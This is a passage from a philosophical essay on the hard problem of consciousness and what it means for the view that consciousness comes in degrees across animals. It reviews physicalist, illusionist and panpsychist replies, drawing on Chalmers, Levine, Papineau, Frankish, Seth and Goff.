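Chalmers's own theory shows that the two claims are separate. He proposes treating experience as a basic feature of the world, as physicists came to treat electric charge, with undiscovered laws connecting it to physical processes. He speculates that simple information processing goes with simple experience and complex processing with complex experience, so a mouse's experience would be simpler than a person's. Someone who thinks no purely physical explanation can solve the hard problem can therefore still accept something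 close to the pattern that the graded view describes.

But the hard problem does make that pattern harder to establish. Levine imagines aliens that behave exactly as we do when in pain but have a hydraulic nervous system, with "D-valves" where we have C-fibres. The aliens feel no pain if pain is the firing of C-fibres, but they do feel it if pain is either the firing of C-fibres or the opening of D-valves. Every observation of human beings fits both hypotheses. To decide between them, we would need to check whether D-valves share whatever makes the firing of C-fibres hurt, and we don't know what that is.

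An octopus is a real case of this kind. Its nervous system resembles ours in some ways and not in others, and without an explanation of feeling we can't be sure which resemblances matter. Levine concludes that we cannot determine the facts about feeling in creatures unlike us. That seems too strong, because scientists often choose between theories that fit the same observations by asking which is simpler or fits better with the rest of what they know. The uncertainty is less of a problem for monkeys, whose nervous systems are much like ours. But it is serious for a scale that includes bees and octopuses, and for anyone who thinks consciousness is all or nothing and wants to know where the line falls.

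Schleisman and Levin (2026) argue in *On the Conflation of Consciousness and Cognitive Complexity* that the evidence that consciousness depends on complexity is tenuous, because human minds and brains vary greatly with no clear difference in consciousness. For example, Helen Keller, who lost her sight and hearing at 19 months, later wrote eloquently about her rich experience. A woman known as EG, who was born without a left temporal lobe, learned Russian well enough to dream in it.

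These cases count against tying consciousness to the richness of the senses or to one standard brain layout. They are weaker evidence against tying it to neural complexity, since Keller presumably had a normally complex brain that received less sensory information, and the rest of EG's brain is far more complex than a frog's. Schleisman and Levin also suggest that consciousness might be a force that uses whatever mechanisms are available, but their examples give this idea no particular support.

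### The comparison with life

The most common reply to the hard problem is that life once seemed just as mysterious. Fitch and colleagues point out that a few centuries ago, people thought no material process could explain life and attributed it to a divine spark or vital force. Biologists then discovered that life is a collection of processes and explained them through physical mechanisms. Godfrey-Smith adds that the concept of life also changed, and that biologists now find it more useful to ask about metabolism and reproduction than whether a virus is alive. The question of why brains feel may one day look just as badly framed.

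Chalmers answers that the two cases are different. People who believed in a vital force doubted that a physical mechanism could grow, reproduce or adapt to its surroundings. These are all functions, so the doubts disappeared once biologists found the mechanisms. With experience, the doubt remains even if we grant that physical mechanisms perform every function. The vital force was also only a hypothesis, which biologists could drop when they no longer needed it, whereas experience is what needs explaining.

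This seems right about the problem as people now understand it. A believer in the vital force could have said what would change his mind, such as a chemical account of reproduction, but nobody can say what a comparable discovery about experience would look like. Fitch and colleagues could reply that people often can't describe a solution before they have it, and they warn that defining consciousness too early may mislead researchers. But they present their optimism as a bet on future science, and the history of biology doesn't show that they are right.

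### One thing under two names

Many philosophers think that pain is a brain process, rather than something that accompanies one. Their main argument is that if a hand's movement away from a hot stove has a complete physical cause in the nerves and muscles, then pain must either be part of that cause or make no difference (unless the movement has two separate causes, each sufficient alone). Papineau, in *The Problem of Consciousness*, notes that earlier scientists were open to special mental forces that moved matter. Most gave up this idea only in the mid-twentieth century, when they came to understand in detail how neurons work electrically and chemically.

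If pain is a brain process, then Chalmers's question rests on a false assumption. *Function and Phenomenology* points out that asking why brain functions are "accompanied" by experience assumes that there are two things. We can ask why the novelist Mary Ann Evans used the pen name George Eliot, or how readers found out, but we don't need to explain why Evans and Eliot were always in the same place, because they were one woman. Papineau takes the same view of pain and the brain.

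Carruthers argues that the gap seems so real because we have two ways to think about the same thing. We can think of a pain as a scientist would, by what it does in the brain, or we can attend to it and think "*this*". The second kind of thought contains no information about neurons, so we can't deduce it from any amount of neuroscience. On The Brains Blog, Carruthers adds that a zombie would have the same two ways of thinking, and would insist that there could be a creature exactly like it but without *this*. Since we could explain in physical terms why the zombie says so, he thinks the same explanation is enough for us.

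Eric Thomson, who raised the objection about cats, imagined alien scientists with no concept of experience. They learn everything about how a cat's brain works, but they can't tell from this that the cat feels anything. Thomson concluded that their theory is missing something. Carruthers replied that a theory doesn't have to give anyone the experiences it describes, and again accused Thomson of assuming an extra property. Thomson accepts physicalism but remained unsatisfied, because he thought Carruthers's argument gives consciousness an exemption that nothing else in biology needs.

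This is probably the best reply for defenders of the graded view, who already hold that consciousness is a brain process. If some quantity in the brain simply is consciousness, we don't need to explain why a small amount of it comes with feeling. But we still need a reason to believe that this quantity is the right one. Readers had good evidence that Eliot and Evans were the same woman, and physicists could show that moving molecules do everything heat does. The evidence about pain is mostly a correlation found in people, and Levine's example of the aliens shows that several identities fit it equally well. Even if Papineau doesn't have to explain why pain is a particular process, defenders of the graded view have to identify that process before using it to rank a crow and a bee.

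### Could experience be an illusion?

Daniel Dennett thought that once scientists have explained what the brain does, including why people talk about their inner lives as they do, nothing about consciousness is left to explain. Keith Frankish defends a similar position, called illusionism. He argues that the brain misrepresents its own activity, so people come to believe that their states have private, indescribable qualities. Illusionists deny that these qualities exist and try to explain why people believe in them, much as one might explain why an audience thinks a magician has sawn a woman in half.

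One argument for illusionism is that a zombie copy of Chalmers would write the same paper about the hard problem, word for word, and physical events in its brain would explain every sentence. If experience is something extra, Chalmers's own sentences have the same physical explanation, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if the paper were true. The essay on Reducing Suffering quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's complaint that if experience is extra, there is both a mysterious redness of red and an entirely separate reason why Chalmers writes about it.

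Chalmers's basic objection is that experience is the central fact a theory has to explain, so a theory that denies it avoids the question. A traveller can seem to see an oasis where there is no water, but if she seems to be in terrible pain, she really is in pain. Illusionists answer that seeming to be in pain consists only of the brain's judgments and reactions. Frankish accepts the consequence that, in one technical sense, "we are zombies".

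Illusionism is consistent, but most people are surer that a toothache hurts than they are of any argument that it doesn't. It also fits poorly with the graded view, because it removes the hard problem by denying that phenomenal consciousness exists, and phenomenal consciousness was supposed to come in degrees. That leaves only a set of brain functions, which everyone agrees can vary.

Tomasik, who doesn't think the hard problem is really hard, accepts something like this result. He compares "conscious" with "table". If people at a picnic eat off a flat rock, whether the rock is a table is only a question about the word. An atom shares a few properties with a table, such as having mass, so he would allow it a tiny degree of tableness. If consciousness works the same way, everything has at least a trace of it. But this continuum follows almost automatically from how Tomasik uses the word, so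 we learn little about bees by placing them on it. He proposes to count a physical process as a conscious emotion if he cares about it morally, which makes the question partly a decision about values.

### Explaining the features first

Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, suggests that scientists work on what he calls the "real problem", which is to explain, predict and control the particular features of experience by studying the brain and body. For example, they could ask why seeing feels so different from being sad, or why a person's hand feels like part of her. Seth hopes that as the answers accumulate, the hard problem will come to seem less mysterious, much as life did.

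Chalmers discussed this approach in 1995 and called it "plausible but limited". For example, orange looks more like red than like blue, and the way the visual system compares wavelengths may explain why. But this explanation takes for granted that colours look like something and accounts only for how they are related.

For the graded view, this limit matters more when it is unclear whether an animal is conscious at all. Someone who already believes that crows and cats are conscious could learn a great deal about how their experiences differ by comparing how their brains organise what they see. Bees also distinguish colours, including ultraviolet, and researchers can map which ones they find similar, but the map would look the same whether or not bees experienced colour.

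Godfrey-Smith also tries to make feeling less mysterious by tracing the history of animal life. In his account, an animal that acts on its surroundings already has a point of view, so experience needs no separate purpose. He says this goes a long way towards closing the explanatory gap for him, though he gives such intuitions little weight.

He describes the gap as a "felt gap", which depends on when an explanation seems complete to us. He thinks part of it is the harmless difference between describing an experience and having one. If the gap is only a feeling, its persistence is weak evidence against materialism, but the relief some readers feel at the end of his story is equally weak evidence that the story has explained experience. Levine would also say that the gap is more than a feeling. Physicists can explain how molecular motion produces the effects of heat, but nobody can yet explain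 in the same way why the firing of C-fibres hurts.

### From Lot's wife to conscious salt

The philosopher Philip Goff takes the hard problem as a reason to look for consciousness far beyond brains. In *Orthodox property dualism+the linguistic theory of vagueness=panpsychism*, Goff (2014) argues that dualists who believe experience is a non-physical property of physical things can't consistently allow borderline cases of consciousness if vagueness comes from language. "Tall" is vague because nobody has decided whether it starts at six feet or at six feet one. "Having an inner life" doesn't seem to have several possible exact meanings like these, except ones that define it by what the brain does, which these dualists reject.

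Goff then imagines God turning the biblical Lot's wife into a pillar of salt one particle at a time. If she was conscious at the start and the pillar wasn't, with no borderline cases in between, then a tiny change to a single particle ended her experience. Goff finds this deeply implausible. He concludes that these dualists must accept that all objects large enough to see are conscious, including the pillar.

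The argument applies only to people who accept its starting points. A materialist can reject the dualism, and anyone persuaded by Schwitzgebel's defence of borderline cases can say that Lot's wife passed through borderline states of consciousness. Even a convinced dualist might find it easier to believe that a single particle can switch consciousness on or off than that a pillar of salt has an inner life.

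Goff has a second argument for panpsychism that doesn't depend on vagueness. In *The Phenomenal Bonding Solution to the Combination Problem*, he argues that physics describes what matter does but not what it is. For example, physicists know an electron's mass only as a tendency to resist acceleration and attract other things. Panpsychists propose that the underlying nature of mass is a very simple kind of experience. If they are right, feeling creatures never descended from unfeeling ones, and nobody has to explain how experience first appeared.

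Panpsychists have to explain how the experiences of countless particles add up to one person's headache, which philosophers call the combination problem. We can imagine a zombie in which every particle has a tiny experience but the whole creature feels nothing. Goff himself once argued in *Why Panpsychism doesn't Help Us Explain Consciousness* that panpsychism can't explain the kind of consciousness we think we have.

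His later paper *How Exactly does Panpsychism Help Explain Consciousness?* considers two ways to address the problem. Panpsychists can propose a basic law under which a new, larger experience appears when particles are arranged in the right way. But dualists can propose such a law without making particles conscious, and the larger experience may have nothing left to do if the particles already cause everything the body does. Panpsychists can instead say that the particles' experiences simply make up the person's, but then the gap seems to reopen between the particles' experiences and hers. Goff combines these options. A new subject (someone who has experiences) appears under a basic law, but the qualities she experiences come from qualities that already existed. He also starts from a conscious universe instead of conscious particles.

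Goff makes a fair case that a world with one basic kind of property is simpler than a dualist's world with two. But his solution still needs a law for when a new subject appears, and that law is what matters most to the graded view. It might require a brain, or a brain of a certain complexity, or something that oak trees also have. The claim that matter is fundamentally conscious doesn't favour any of these possibilities.

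### What defenders of the graded view concede

Irwin accepts that the gap is still open, and that it would remain even if researchers knew exactly which brain processes go with consciousness. He lists it among three unsolved mysteries. Another is what determines which brain activity becomes conscious, since much of it never does.

He does report several replies. The neuroscientist Gerald Edelman agreed with Chalmers that explaining functions doesn't explain experience, but said that a theory needn't recreate what it describes, just as "a theory to account for a hurricane is not a hurricane". That is true, but Chalmers was asking for a theory that explains experience, not one that recreates it. A good theory of hurricanes explains why certain conditions of air and sea produce one, and no theory of the brain yet explains why certain signals produce pain in the same way.

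Irwin also compares neurons to the pixels on a computer screen, which people see as one picture rather than separate dots. This may help explain why people aren't aware of their individual neurons. But someone who knew the colour and position of every pixel could work out that the screen showed a face, and the face looks like something only because a person sees it.

Irwin thinks most neuroscientists expect new data and a better vocabulary to reveal how experience arises from the brain, but he adds, "We are not there yet though." This gap barely weakens his central claim that consciousness and neural complexity are correlated. But when he defines consciousness as "arising from" a nervous system, he is stating something he expects science to explain but that it has not yet explained.

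Fitch and colleagues, a biologist and two philosophers, complain that the hard problem has drawn attention away from more promising research. They prefer a question from Dennett: once an animal becomes conscious of something, "then what happens?" For instance, if painful feelings help animals learn to avoid places where they were hurt, an animal without those feelings should learn less well. Researchers could test this prediction.

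They also use this idea against zombies. If feeling does a job that nothing else can do, a creature without feeling would behave differently from us, so a perfect imitation would be impossible. They acknowledge that this may beg the question, and it does, because a zombie has all the nerve signals a person has, and a believer in zombies will say those signals do the job. The argument does show that anyone who believes in zombies must accept that the signals would produce the same behaviour without feeling.

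They say that both questions need answers, and they don't want scientists to ignore what experience is like. Putting Dennett's question first is a sensible way to organise research, since experiments can make progress on it. But to find out what consciousness does for an octopus, researchers have to compare what the octopus does consciously with what it does unconsciously. They can usually tell the two apart in people by asking them, but with an octopus they have to rely on markers, which means judging which similarities to humans matter.
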